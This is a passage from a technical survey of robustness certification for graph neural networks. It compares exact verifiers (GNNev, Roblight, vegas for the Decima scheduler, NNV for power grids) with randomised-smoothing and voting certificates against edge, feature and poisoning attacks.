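| Citeseer | 10 | 9.51 s | 3,308 | 10.26 s | 3,307 |
| Citeseer | 50 | 9.41 s | 3,295 | 10.37 s | 3,305 |

GNNev was clearly faster than SCIP-MPNN on Cora, but its lead on Citeseer nearly disappeared as the budget grew, and at 50 deletions it solved ten fewer nodes. On Enzymes with five deletions, GNNev solved 152 of the 600 graphs and SCIP-MPNN solved 35.

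GNNev also handles edge additions, but only for absent edges that the user declares fragile. Cora has more than 7.3 million absent directed edges, far too many to encode. In the node classification experiments, the fragile set contained one randomly chosen absent edge per node. GNNev's answer is exact for that set but does not cover an attacker who adds a different edge.

Features can change too, each within its own range. GNNev sets no limit on how many of them change, so it cannot model an attacker who flips at most ten words.

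### Vulnerable fraud detectors

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska applied GNNev to networks that detect fraudulent users on Amazon and fraudulent reviews on Yelp. For each dataset, they sampled 1,000 correctly classified nodes whose three-step neighbourhoods contained at most 200 nodes.

One of the 25 features in the Amazon data is username length, which a fraudster can easily choose. When GNNev let only this feature vary, between 1 and 10, it found successful attacks on 29.1% of the sampled nodes. The network used mean aggregation and was 97.55% accurate. For the most harmful single feature across the two datasets, 75.8% of nodes were vulnerable.

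These shares count only nodes for which GNNev found a concrete attack, not nodes that merely lack a certificate. However, an attack allowed by the chosen perturbation model may not produce a realistic graph. On MUTAG, GNNev found single edge changes that made the network wrongly predict that a molecule had a property, but some of the altered graphs were not chemically valid molecules.

The study also found that networks with mean aggregation were more vulnerable to deletions than those with sum or max on Cora, Citeseer and Amazon. Roblight's results for four-layer networks do not show this pattern. On Cora, a single deletion could change the prediction for 535 nodes with mean aggregation and 580 with sum. The difference the study found may therefore come from the particular networks rather than from the aggregation.

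### Roblight: graphs with unknown edges

Roblight works with incomplete graphs instead of using a general-purpose solver. In an incomplete graph, each pair of nodes has an edge, no edge or an unknown edge. Deciding all the unknown edges gives a completion of the graph. An incomplete graph represents all its completions, so it serves as an abstract element. At the start, all fragile edges are unknown. Roblight then applies two quick tests.

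It first sets every unknown edge to its original state and runs the network. If the prediction is wrong, the edges changed so far form an attack. Otherwise, it propagates interval bounds through the incomplete graph. The prediction is robust on all completions if

lower bound of the predicted class's score ≥ upper bound of every rival's score.

The preprint reverses this comparison. This must be a mistake, because the reversed condition would hold only if every completion were misclassified.

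If neither test decides the case, Roblight picks an unknown edge and creates two incomplete graphs, one with the edge and one without it. It first explores the branch that changes the edge, because that branch uses one unit of the budget and so leaves fewer changes to check. When the budget runs out, the remaining edges must keep their original state. The first test is decisive then, and also when no unknown edges are left, so the search always ends with a correct answer.

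The order of splitting affects the running time. Roblight first splits on unknown edges close to the target, since they influence the target's scores through more layers. It also stores the values and bounds from the previous step, so after deciding one edge, it recomputes them only for nodes that the edge can affect and that can still influence the target.

### Why the weights should come before the sum

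The layer formula aggregates the neighbours' vectors and then multiplies the result by W₂. For sums and means, multiplying each neighbour's vector by W₂ before aggregating gives the same result when the graph is known and tighter bounds when edges are unknown.

Suppose a neighbour with hidden vector (3, 2) has an unknown edge to v, and a unit at v has weights 1 and −1. The neighbour contributes 3 − 2 = 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it does not. Aggregating first gives a range from 0 to 3 for the first entry and from 0 to 2 for the second, so the weighted sum ranges from −2 to 3. The value 3 would require the edge to exist for the first entry and be absent for the second. Multiplying by the weights first gives a contribution of 1, which the unknown edge widens to a range from 0 to 1, the tightest possible.

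The general argument takes two steps. Let the neighbour's vector have lower bounds r_j and upper bounds s_j, and write a_j⁺ and a_j⁻ for the positive and negative parts of the weights. Multiplying first gives the upper bound

max(0, Σ_j (a_j⁺ s_j + a_j⁻ r_j)).

Aggregating first gives

Σ_j (a_j⁺ max(s_j, 0) + a_j⁻ min(r_j, 0)).

Each term of the second sum is at least 0, because a_j⁻ and min(r_j, 0) are both at most 0. Each is also at least as large as the matching term inside the first expression, so the second bound is never smaller than the first. The same argument applies to lower bounds with the signs reversed.

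With max aggregation, swapping the order of aggregation and weight multiplication can change the result. Suppose the neighbours are (3, 0) and (0, 2) and both weights are 1. Taking the maximum first gives (3, 2) and then 5, while multiplying first gives 3 and 2, whose maximum is 3. Hojny and colleagues' bounds for sums already apply the weights first, whereas GNNev bounds the aggregate of each entry before multiplying by the weights.

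In Roblight, the new order saves time mainly because, when a neighbour's vector changes, one multiplication serves all the nodes that receive it. On Cora with sum aggregation, using the original order instead raised the average time from 0.002 to 0.021 seconds but barely changed how much of the search tree Roblight explored.

The order of splitting had a greater effect. Without the preference for nearby edges, the average time rose to 0.048 seconds, and without any of the optimisations it was more than 5 seconds. These averages include only cases that every version could solve.

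Budget-aware bounds made no measurable difference in the same test. Lu, Tan and Benedikt suggest that they tighten the ranges too little to make up for the time spent on extra sorting. The large local budget may also explain the result. It was 10, but a node in Cora has two incoming edges on average, so the budget hardly restricts what can happen at a single node.

### Roblight against the solver-based tools

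Lu, Tan and Benedikt compared the three tools on networks with four layers and 32 hidden units per node. The attacker could delete 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges, so each node gives four cases. Each case had a time limit of 300 seconds. Each tool's average time includes only the cases it solved, which favours tools with many timeouts.

| Dataset | Aggregation | Rival classes | Cases | Roblight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
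|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | sum | one | 10,832 | 10,812 in 0.36 s | 7,509 in 27 s | 8,912 in 54 s |
| Cora | sum | all | 10,832 | 10,826 in 0.22 s | 8,122 in 23 s | not supported |
| Cora | max | all | 10,832 | 10,813 in 0.36 s | 7,092 in 94 s | not supported |
| Cora | mean | all | 10,832 | 10,832 in 0.11 s | 7,473 in 24 s | not supported |
| Citeseer | sum | one | 13,248 | 13,222 in 0.13 s | 12,193 in 15 s | 12,935 in 13 s |
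| Citeseer | max | all | 13,248 | 13,206 in 0.26 s | 11,020 in 71 s | not supported |

Roblight solved over 99% of the cases in every row and was at least 75 times as fast. Its bounds are looser than those of a linear programme, but each step takes very little time. On Cora with sum aggregation, testing an incomplete graph took about 0.005 milliseconds. Lu, Tan and Benedikt attribute the advantage to their search's use of the graph network's structure, which a general solver cannot exploit.

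SCIP-MPNN solved more cases than GNNev here, whereas Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska found the opposite for three layers. The two comparisons also differed in SCIP-MPNN's underlying solver and the available memory, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

On graph classification, where edges could be added or deleted between any two nodes, Roblight solved all 1,128 MUTAG cases in an average of 0.14 seconds. SCIP-MPNN solved 478 in an average of 129 seconds. Very few of the predictions were robust (58 on MUTAG), and running the network on slightly changed graphs quickly reveals when a prediction is not robust.

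Roblight can also compute the largest number of deletions that a prediction withstands. For the sum network on Cora, 1,447 of the 2,708 nodes kept their class under every possible set of deletions. Of the 1,244 vulnerable nodes, three quarters changed class after one or two deletions. Roblight could not decide the remaining 17 nodes within ten minutes each.

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that Roblight outperforms GNNev, but note that it covers only edge changes and cannot produce proof certificates. By a certificate they mean a record of the proof that an independent program can check without trusting the verifier. Mixed-integer programming solvers can produce such records in principle. Roblight's search tree could arguably serve as one too, since a checker could recompute the interval bounds at the end of each branch.

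Even with Roblight, exact verification is limited to small networks. Lu, Tan and Benedikt knew of no tool with published exact results beyond four layers and 32 hidden units per layer.

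## A verified system: job schedulers that use graph neural networks

Verifiers can handle much deeper networks when the graph stays fixed and only the features vary. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) analysed a 140-layer network that selects which work a computing cluster does next. They checked whether a user can get a job scheduled earlier by lying about it, which is a different property from the one robustness certifiers check.

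### The scheduler

The network belongs to Decima, a scheduler that Mao and colleagues introduced in 2019. A job consists of stages, and each stage consists of tasks that can run in parallel. Decima represents a job as a directed graph in which each stage is a node with an edge to every stage that needs its output. Jobs waiting at the same time form unconnected parts of one graph.

Each stage has five features. Two describe the work, namely the total duration of the tasks and their number. The other three concern the executors, the processes that run tasks. From the features x_i of stage i, the network computes a vector

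e_i = g(Σ_j f(e_j)) + x_i,

where j runs over the stages that directly depend on i, and f and g are small feedforward networks. A further network summarises all the jobs in a vector z. Each stage that is ready to run then gets a score p_i = h(e_i, z), and the scheduler picks the stage with the highest score.

Wu and colleagues trained their own copy of Decima with its published code and default settings.

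### Can a user gain by exaggerating?

A scheduler is strategy-proof if users cannot benefit from misreporting their needs. Simple rules such as "first in, first out" have this property, but a trained network may not.

Suppose that Decima would next run a stage from some job, and that a dishonest user owns a different job, a. For every ready stage i of job a, let D_i be the true total duration and n_i the true number of tasks. The user may report any D′_i and n′_i that satisfy

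D_i ≤ D′_i ≤ λD_i,  n_i ≤ n′_i ≤ λn_i,  D′_i / n′_i ≥ D_i / n_i.

With λ = 20, a stage with 10 tasks and a total of 100 seconds can pass for one with up to 200 tasks and 2,000 seconds, as long as the average stays at 10 seconds or more per task. Single-step strategy-proofness means that, for all such reports,

every ready stage i of job a has a rival j in another job with p_j ≥ p_i.

Unlike robustness, this property allows the scheduler's decision to change, provided that the dishonest user's job doesn't come next.

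The definition covers only exaggeration, so a proof of this property does not cover users who understate their jobs. Users may have more reason to understate than to exaggerate, because Decima is trained to minimise average completion time, and running short jobs first reduces it.

A lie could also benefit a job's owner at a later decision, so Wu and colleagues define T-step strategy-proofness. If a job would not run within the next T decisions when its owner is honest, then no allowed report may cause any of its stages to run within those decisions. The single-step property is the case T = 1. The multi-step version assumes that no new jobs arrive in the meantime.

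They also checked a multi-step property called 2-locality. It holds if the scheduler, after switching to a job with at least two stages left, picks that job at least twice in a row. This property could have explained Decima's good performance, because keeping an executor on the same job avoids moving data, though it is not necessarily desirable.

### Unrolling the network

The formula for e_i uses the vectors of later stages, but a job's graph has no cycles. The certifier can therefore start with the final stages, which depend only on their own features, and work backwards. Each step adds another copy of f and g with the same weights. The result is an ordinary feedforward network, apart from connections that skip layers because x_i enters again at every step.

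No layer in Decima's component networks has more than 32 units, but unrolling makes the network deep and large. With ten jobs, the unrolled network had a median of 10,997 activation units. These are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

### Forward and backward passes

Wu and colleagues' tool, vegas, begins with a forward pass that uses DeepPoly's linear bounds. If these bounds are too loose, the tool assumes that the property fails and works backwards from the output. At each layer, it solves two linear programmes per unit to find the lowest and highest values compatible with a failure. The next forward pass uses these narrower ranges.

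A small example with ordinary ReLUs shows how this helps. Let z be a hidden value between −1 and 1, and suppose the property holds if

m = 0.1 + ReLU(z + 0.5) − ReLU(z)

is positive. The true minimum is 0.1. DeepPoly replaces the first ReLU with the lower line z + 0.5 and the second with the upper line 0.5z + 0.5, which gives m ≥ 0.1 + 0.5z. At z = −1 this is −0.4, so the forward pass proves nothing.

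The backward pass now adds the assumption m ≤ 0 to the triangle relaxations of both ReLUs. Together, these constraints allow only values of z between −0.8 and −0.2. In that range ReLU(z) is exactly 0, so the second forward pass gives m ≥ 0.1. This contradicts the assumption, so the property holds.

The tool repeats the two passes until a round determines the sign of no more units' inputs, usually within six rounds. If the property is still undecided, it gives the narrowed ranges to the solver Gurobi, which searches for an exact answer with a mixed-integer programme.

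### Checking several stages at once

A job can have several ready stages, and the verifier has to show that none of them can be selected. The same network h scores all of them, so vegas first tries to treat them as one.

Suppose the vectors of three stages are single numbers with ranges −2 to 2, −1 to 3 and 3 to 5. The tool creates an artificial stage whose value ranges from −2 to 5. If this stage can never win, neither can any of the three, so one check replaces three. The check may fail only because the merged range is too wide, so after a failure the tool removes the stage whose absence shrinks the range most, here the third, and checks it separately. The other two then share the range −2 to 3, which makes a proof more likely.

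### Following several decisions

For a multi-step property, vegas builds the possible sequences of decisions step by step. At each step it finds which stages could come next under some allowed report, and it drops any sequence that can no longer violate the property.

A sequence of decisions is possible only if a single report leads to all of them. Suppose a user can report a value r from 1 to 10. The scheduler picks stage A first only if r is at most 5, and picks stage C after A only if r is above 7. No report leads to A followed by C, but an analysis that doesn't carry the limit on r from the first decision to the second will count this sequence as possible.

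Keeping all earlier decisions means encoding the network again for every step, and the full encoding soon becomes too large. However, running a stage changes the graphs of only a few jobs, often just one, so the encodings of the other jobs can be reused. With five jobs and five decisions, encoding every job at every step takes 25 job encodings. If only one job changes each time, nine are enough, five for the first decision and one for each of the next four. Wu and colleagues call this proof transfer, although it reuses parts of the encoding and not finished proofs.

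### What the checks found

The single-step tests covered 298 cases with λ = 20 and a limit of one hour per case. Wu and colleagues chose situations in which the two leading jobs had similar scores, and they made the owner of the second job the dishonest user. The table shows how many cases each version solved, by proof or counterexample.

| Method, followed by Gurobi if needed | Five jobs (66 cases) | Ten jobs (232 cases) |
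|---|---|---|
| forward pass only | 26 | 207 |
| one backward pass and a second forward pass | 46 | 224 |
| repeated passes | 49 | 226 |

The first row matches the best exact configuration of ERAN, a general-purpose verifier built on DeepPoly. Repeated passes solved 18% more cases overall and nearly twice as many with five jobs. Wu and colleagues did not run other verifiers, because they knew of none that could handle the architecture without a lot of programming.

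The five-job cases were harder even though their networks were about half the size, possibly because a proof needs only one other job with a higher score, and the ten-job cases have more jobs to choose from.

Wu and colleagues report 257 cases proved, 20 refuted and 28 unresolved, which add up to 305 rather than 298. The version with one backward pass also left 28 cases unresolved, so the totals may mix results from different runs. Of the 298 cases, about 86% were proved and 7% refuted, with 7% to 9% unresolved. Because the cases were deliberately difficult, these shares do not estimate how often users could cheat Decima in practice, but the 20 counterexamples show that it is not always strategy-proof.

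Without Gurobi, the backward passes mattered even more. For a smaller exaggeration limit, λ = 8, a forward pass alone proved none of the 298 cases, while repeated passes proved 119. Merging stages mainly saved time. Among the ten-job cases with at least four ready stages in the dishonest user's job, merging solved the same 66 cases in about half the time.

The multi-step tests covered the next five decisions from 55 starting situations, with λ = 10. The full encoding with reuse finished in every case, taking 19 minutes on average. Without reuse, it exceeded the two-hour limit in 15 cases. Ignoring earlier decisions cut the average to 6 minutes but introduced impossible sequences in 30 cases. In one of these, the analysis included 203 sequences when only two were possible.

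For those 30 situations, Wu and colleagues compared what the two approaches could establish.

| Property | Ignoring earlier decisions: proved | Full encoding: proved | Full encoding: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-step strategy-proofness | 19 | 22 | 8 |
| 2-locality | 8 | 13 | 17 |

In 8 of the 30 situations, an exaggerated report could bring a job forward into the next five decisions. The failures of 2-locality suggest that Decima's performance has other causes.

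All these results concern particular sets of jobs. Proving strategy-proofness for a whole range of job sets would require two copies of the network, one for the honest reports and one for the false ones. The condition on average task duration would also become nonlinear, because the true values would be unknowns too. Wu and colleagues left this for later work.

### Continuous features on a fixed graph

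The input set is much simpler here than in the citation networks because Decima's users have no flip budget and can exaggerate the duration and task count of every ready stage at once. If each feature varies independently within its own range, a box contains exactly the allowed inputs, so the analysis can start at the input layer without losing precision.

The condition on average task duration cuts off part of the box, so for one stage the ratios D′/D and n′/n fill a triangle with corners (1, 1), (20, 1) and (20, 20). Linear inequalities describe this triangle exactly. A zonotope cannot, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, although Wu and colleagues write that zonotopes can represent their input sets exactly. Task counts are whole numbers, but the verifier allows fractions, so a counterexample might involve a stage with 12.5 tasks.

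The nodes are still interdependent because the scores of all ready stages use the same summary z. Bounding each score separately would lose this dependence. Linear bounds keep it, but they loosen at every undecided activation, and the errors accumulate in a network of 140 layers.

### Voltage predictions in power grids

A more recent application, also with continuous features, is power grids. Operators need to know the voltage at each bus, a connection point in the grid, and graph networks can predict it faster than solving the power-flow equations. Tumlin and colleagues used NNV3 to check whether the predicted voltages on the IEEE 24-bus test grid stayed within safe limits when the active and reactive power at each bus varied slightly. NNV's tutorial *Graph Neural Networks* sets these limits at 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal voltage.

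NNV's *Graph Neural Network Reachability* describes the enclosing set as all feature matrices

X = C + Σ_i α_i B_i, with linear inequalities on the α_i.

Because the graph is fixed, only the ReLUs need an approximation. Some of the networks also use line properties, such as impedance, as edge features. These can vary too, but the set of lines is fixed.

The same document assigns one factor α to each feature column, which would make the power at all 24 buses rise and fall together. A proof for that set of inputs would not cover one bus drawing more while another draws less. The tutorial instead gives every entry its own range, and only this version matches the perturbations that Tumlin and colleagues describe.

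According to the tutorial, NNV verified 70% to 99% of the power-flow predictions, depending on the size of the perturbation. On a related task, predicting cascading failures, it verified 99 of 100 graphs, compared with 86 for CORA, Ladner and colleagues' toolbox. Polynomial zonotopes have less of an advantage here, probably because the network does not multiply unknown edge weights by unknown features when the graph is fixed. For a 118-bus grid, cutting the graph down to the 15 to 35 buses around the target kept verification time under 90 seconds.

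Tumlin and colleagues call their test, which used ten graphs per architecture, a feasibility demonstration. The test also covers only the predicted voltage, not the actual voltage. According to the tutorial, operators don't need to act on buses verified as safe, but this is sound advice only if the predictions are accurate. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model of AC power flow* (2026) addresses this problem by searching for inputs where the network predicts a value within the limits but the power-flow equations give one outside them.

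## Guarantees for a modified classifier: randomised smoothing and voting

The certifiers described so far analyse a trained network layer by layer. Another approach builds a new classifier that runs the network on many altered copies of the graph and outputs the most common answer. If a change to the graph can affect only some of the copies, counting votes gives a guarantee without any bounds on weights or ReLUs. The guarantee applies to the most common answer, not to the network's own prediction on the original graph.

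### Random noise and a majority answer

Randomised smoothing alters the copies at random. Suppose the smoothed classifier deletes each word in a paper's features with probability 0.6 before it runs the network, and the network predicts class A on 95% of these random copies. If an attacker adds one word to the paper, the noise deletes it with probability 0.6, which leaves a random copy of the original. The network therefore still predicts class A on at least 0.6 · 0.95 = 0.57 of the copies, which is a majority. With two added words, the guaranteed share falls to 0.36 · 0.95, or about 0.34, which is below one half, so the certificate fails.

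Removing words does less damage. A fraction 0.6^k of the original's random copies already lack the k words that the attacker removes, and these look just like copies of the attacked paper. At most 5% of all copies go to another class. Even if every one of them lacks those k words, class A keeps a share of at least

1 − 0.05 / 0.6^k,

which is 0.61 for four words and 0.36 for five. The same vote therefore certifies one addition or four removals.

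This argument does not depend on the network's architecture or depth. However, *EvA* (2025) points out that computing the exact shares is often intractable, so the certifier estimates them from random samples. The certificate then holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99%, and the classifier abstains if the two leading classes are too close.

Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann introduced an efficient version of randomised smoothing for graphs in 2020. It uses separate probabilities for adding and deleting entries, which matters because graphs are sparse. Adding each absent edge of Cora-ML with a probability of 1% would insert about 45,000 edges into a graph with about 8,000.

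More noise hides the attacker's changes more often but also leaves the network less information. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) mentions another drawback, which is that the regions assigned to each class can shrink or drift as the noise grows.

### Intercepting messages

The 2020 method treats the network as a black box, so it makes no use of the fact that a changed node can affect the target only through a path of edges. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, build their certificate on this fact. Their attacker controls a few nodes and can rewrite all of their features. The smoothed classifier deletes each edge with probability p_d and masks all features of each node with probability p_a. A controlled node can influence the target only if its features stay visible and at least one path to the target survives. For a node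 with a single path of length ℓ, the probability of this is

Δ = (1 − p_d)^ℓ · (1 − p_a).

In the worst case, the attacker decides the network's answer whenever a message arrives. This can lower the leading class's share by Δ and raise a rival's by Δ, so the prediction is safe if the lead exceeds 2Δ. If the attacker controls several nodes, Δ is at most 1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − Δᵢ), where Δᵢ is the value for node i alone.

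The table uses p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794, which Scholten and colleagues chose for one of their experiments, and assumes that the leading class has 70% of the vote and the runner-up 30%.

| Position of the controlled nodes | Δ for one node | Controlled nodes certified |
|---|---|---|
| the target itself | 0.206 | 0 |
| direct neighbours | 0.142 | 1 |
| two edges away, one path each | 0.098 | 2 |

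Messages can take more routes through a denser graph, so sparser graphs allow stronger certificates. When Scholten and colleagues reduced Cora-ML from 15,962 directed edges to 14,606, certified robustness rose significantly while accuracy stayed at 80%. This result assumes that the attacker acts after the edges are removed. The certificate also requires a known graph, because an attacker who could insert edges could create new paths.

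The method needs few samples. On Cora-ML, its certificates stopped improving after 2,000 samples. Sampling took 17 seconds and preprocessing took 8, while the 2020 method used a million samples and took up to 25 minutes. Graph attention networks, which learn their neighbour weights, gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than GCNs. Scholten and colleagues suspect that the GCN's degree normalisation works poorly under random edge deletion.

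### Dividing the graph and counting votes

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) replaces the random copies with a fixed set of T subgraphs, so its guarantee involves no sampling error. A hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number, assigns each edge to one subgraph using the edge's two end nodes. Every subgraph keeps all nodes and features but only the edges assigned to it. The same network classifies the target in each subgraph, and each answer counts as one vote.

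Hashing assigns each edge to a subgraph independently of the other edges, so adding or deleting an edge alters only one subgraph and changes at most one vote. If edges were assigned in order instead, one inserted edge could move all later edges to different subgraphs.

Suppose class A gets 70 votes and class B gets 30. Each altered vote can move from A to B, which narrows the lead by two. After 19 changes, A still leads by at least 51 to 49. After 20, the count may be 50 to 50, and AGNNCert breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered class. The certified budget is 20 if A has the lower number and 19 otherwise. In general, the budget is the lead, minus one if the leading class would lose a tie, divided by two and rounded down. The full version of *AGNNCert* proves this for any number of classes. Since the lead cannot exceed T, the budget cannot exceed T/2.

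The same count covers changes to nodes. A node without edges in a subgraph cannot influence any other node in it, so injecting a node with three edges alters at most three votes. This is a weak guarantee against a fake account with hundreds of connections. Li and Wang therefore offer a second version that assigns nodes to subgraphs. It splits each edge into two directed ones, and each subgraph contains only the edges that leave its nodes, so all messages a node sends belong to one subgraph.

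| Change | Votes affected when dividing edges | Votes affected when dividing nodes |
|---|---|---|
| add or delete an edge | 1 | 1 |
| inject or delete a node with k edges | k | 1 |
| rewrite the features of a node with k edges | k | 1 |

In the second version, changing an edge can alter two subgraphs, one for each direction. But in each subgraph the change affects only the receiving node, because that node passes no messages on, so any target loses at most one vote.

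These limits do not hold for changes to the target's own features. Every subgraph includes those features, so altering them can change all T votes. Li and Wang state their theorem for any target, but the proof considers only a changed node's influence on other nodes. The certificate does not cover one of their motivating examples, in which a fake user edits their profile to avoid detection.

### Results, and what the votes depend on

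Li and Wang tested both versions on four datasets for node classification and four for graph classification. The table gives ordinary accuracy, without an attack, for GCNs. (This MUTAG collection has 4,337 graphs, unlike the smaller one that Hojny and colleagues used.)

| Dataset | Task | GCN alone | Voting, edges divided | Voting, nodes divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | nodes | 73% | 70% | 68% |
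| Citeseer | nodes | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| PubMed | nodes | 86% | 81% | 82% |
| Amazon-C | nodes | 81% | 76% | 76% |
| AIDS | graphs | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| MUTAG | graphs | 71% | 66% | 65% |
| Proteins | graphs | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| DD | graphs | 80% | 79% | 81% |

Voting reduced accuracy by at most six percentage points. Certified accuracy, the share of test cases whose predictions are both correct and certified, was about 70% for node classification at a budget of 200 changes and about 60% for graph classification at a budget of 10.

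Li and Wang give defaults of 30 subgraphs for node classification and 300 for graph classification, but they probably swapped the two. On Cora-ML, certifying took hundreds of times as long as running the plain GCN, but on AIDS it took only about 15 times as long. Certifying 200 changes requires at least 400 subgraphs, so even 300 would not be enough.

With so many subgraphs, the high budgets for nodes are less impressive than they seem. A Cora-ML node has 5.6 edges on average. If T is 400, a target with six edges has no edges in at least 394 subgraphs. In these, the network receives only the target's own features, so it must give the same answer each time. The lead is then at least 388 votes, which certifies at least 193 changes however the network uses the graph. The voted prediction is the network's prediction from the target's features alone, as it is for any node with fewer than T/2 edges.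 That probably includes most nodes even in Amazon-C, where the average is 71.5 edges. A split of 70 to 30 can arise only if the target has at least 30 edges.

A natural comparison is therefore a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which classifies each node from its own features and ignores all edges. None of the changes that AGNNCert covers in node classification can affect its predictions. Li and Wang did not include this baseline.

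Graph classification differs because each subgraph contributes different edges to the pooled result. On this task, AGNNCert improved on GNNCert, an earlier voting method that divides edges and features separately and therefore needs T² subgraphs to cover both. On the Proteins dataset, AGNNCert certified robustness against up to 15 changes to edges and features, compared with 7 for GNNCert.

Voting also scales to very large graphs. On Amazon2M, a graph of 2.4 million products, AGNNCert with 80 subgraphs reached 68% accuracy, against 72% for the graph neural network alone, and raised the test time from 1.1 to 107 seconds. Li and Wang also report budgets of up to 50 changes on this dataset, but these need at least 100 subgraphs, so the 68% accuracy, measured with 80, does not apply to them.

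In a comparison on node injection, certifying PubMed took almost 17 hours with Bi-RS, a smoothing method that uses 50,000 samples, and about 45 seconds with AGNNCert.

### Poisoned training data

Voting can also protect against an attacker who changes the training data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PGNNCert, which divides every training graph as AGNNCert does and trains a separate classifier on each group of subgraphs. If training is deterministic, a classifier whose data did not change keeps the same weights, so its vote can't change either. On Proteins, with five poisoned edges, PGNNCert had a certified accuracy of 51.8%, compared with 20.5% for bagging, which trains its classifiers on random samples of the training data.

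Node classification is harder because dividing a sparse graph leaves little to learn from. Gosch and colleagues found that when Cora-ML is divided into more than 50 parts, the subgraphs have almost no edges. With 60 parts, PGNNCert's certified accuracy against edge poisoning was below that of an MLP on every dataset they tried. Dividing labels causes a similar problem. When the labels of Cora-ML were split into 80 parts, the voting classifier's accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a GCN trained on all the labels.

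Their own method, ST-GPA, fills in the missing information before the final training. In each part, it predicts additional labels and adds edges between nodes that probably share a class. Each part uses only its own share of the data that an attacker might have changed, so one poisoned edge or label still affects only one vote. These additions brought accuracy back up to around 80% when labels were divided and 76% when edges were divided. The method relies on neighbours usually having the same class. On synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

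### Why the percentages are not comparable

Smoothing and voting need no new mathematics for each architecture. They can cover node injection and use networks far larger than exact verifiers can handle. But the certificate applies only to the modified classifier, so a user has to deploy that classifier, which loses some accuracy and runs the network many times for every prediction. Layer-by-layer analysis certifies the network as trained, without changing its predictions or the computation needed to run it, but it has to bound every operation and loses precision or speed as networks grow.

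If one approach certifies 70% of predictions and the other 55%, the first is not necessarily better, even on the same dataset. The two figures describe different classifiers, which may differ in accuracy, and a classifier that always gives the same answer would have a certified share of 100%. The figures may also count different predictions. Zügner and Günnemann, and Chen and colleagues, count all robust predictions, while Li and Wang count only the correct ones. If a network is 80% accurate and 60% of its predictions are certified, its certified accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

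The budgets also differ. In Zügner and Günnemann's guarantee, a budget of 12 changes allows 12 flipped words anywhere in the neighbourhood, including at the target. In Li and Wang's, it can allow entirely new features at 12 other nodes, but no change to the target's own features. Neither guarantee implies the other. Unlike the other two kinds of certificate, smoothing certificates also have a small chance of being wrong.

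A fair comparison would use the same data, attacker and measure for every method, and include an MLP. The choice of test nodes also matters. Scholten and colleagues point out that if the test nodes are already in the training graph, an MLP can learn to copy a GNN's predictions for them. The MLP then achieves high accuracy and is unaffected by messages from other nodes, although it may do worse on new nodes.
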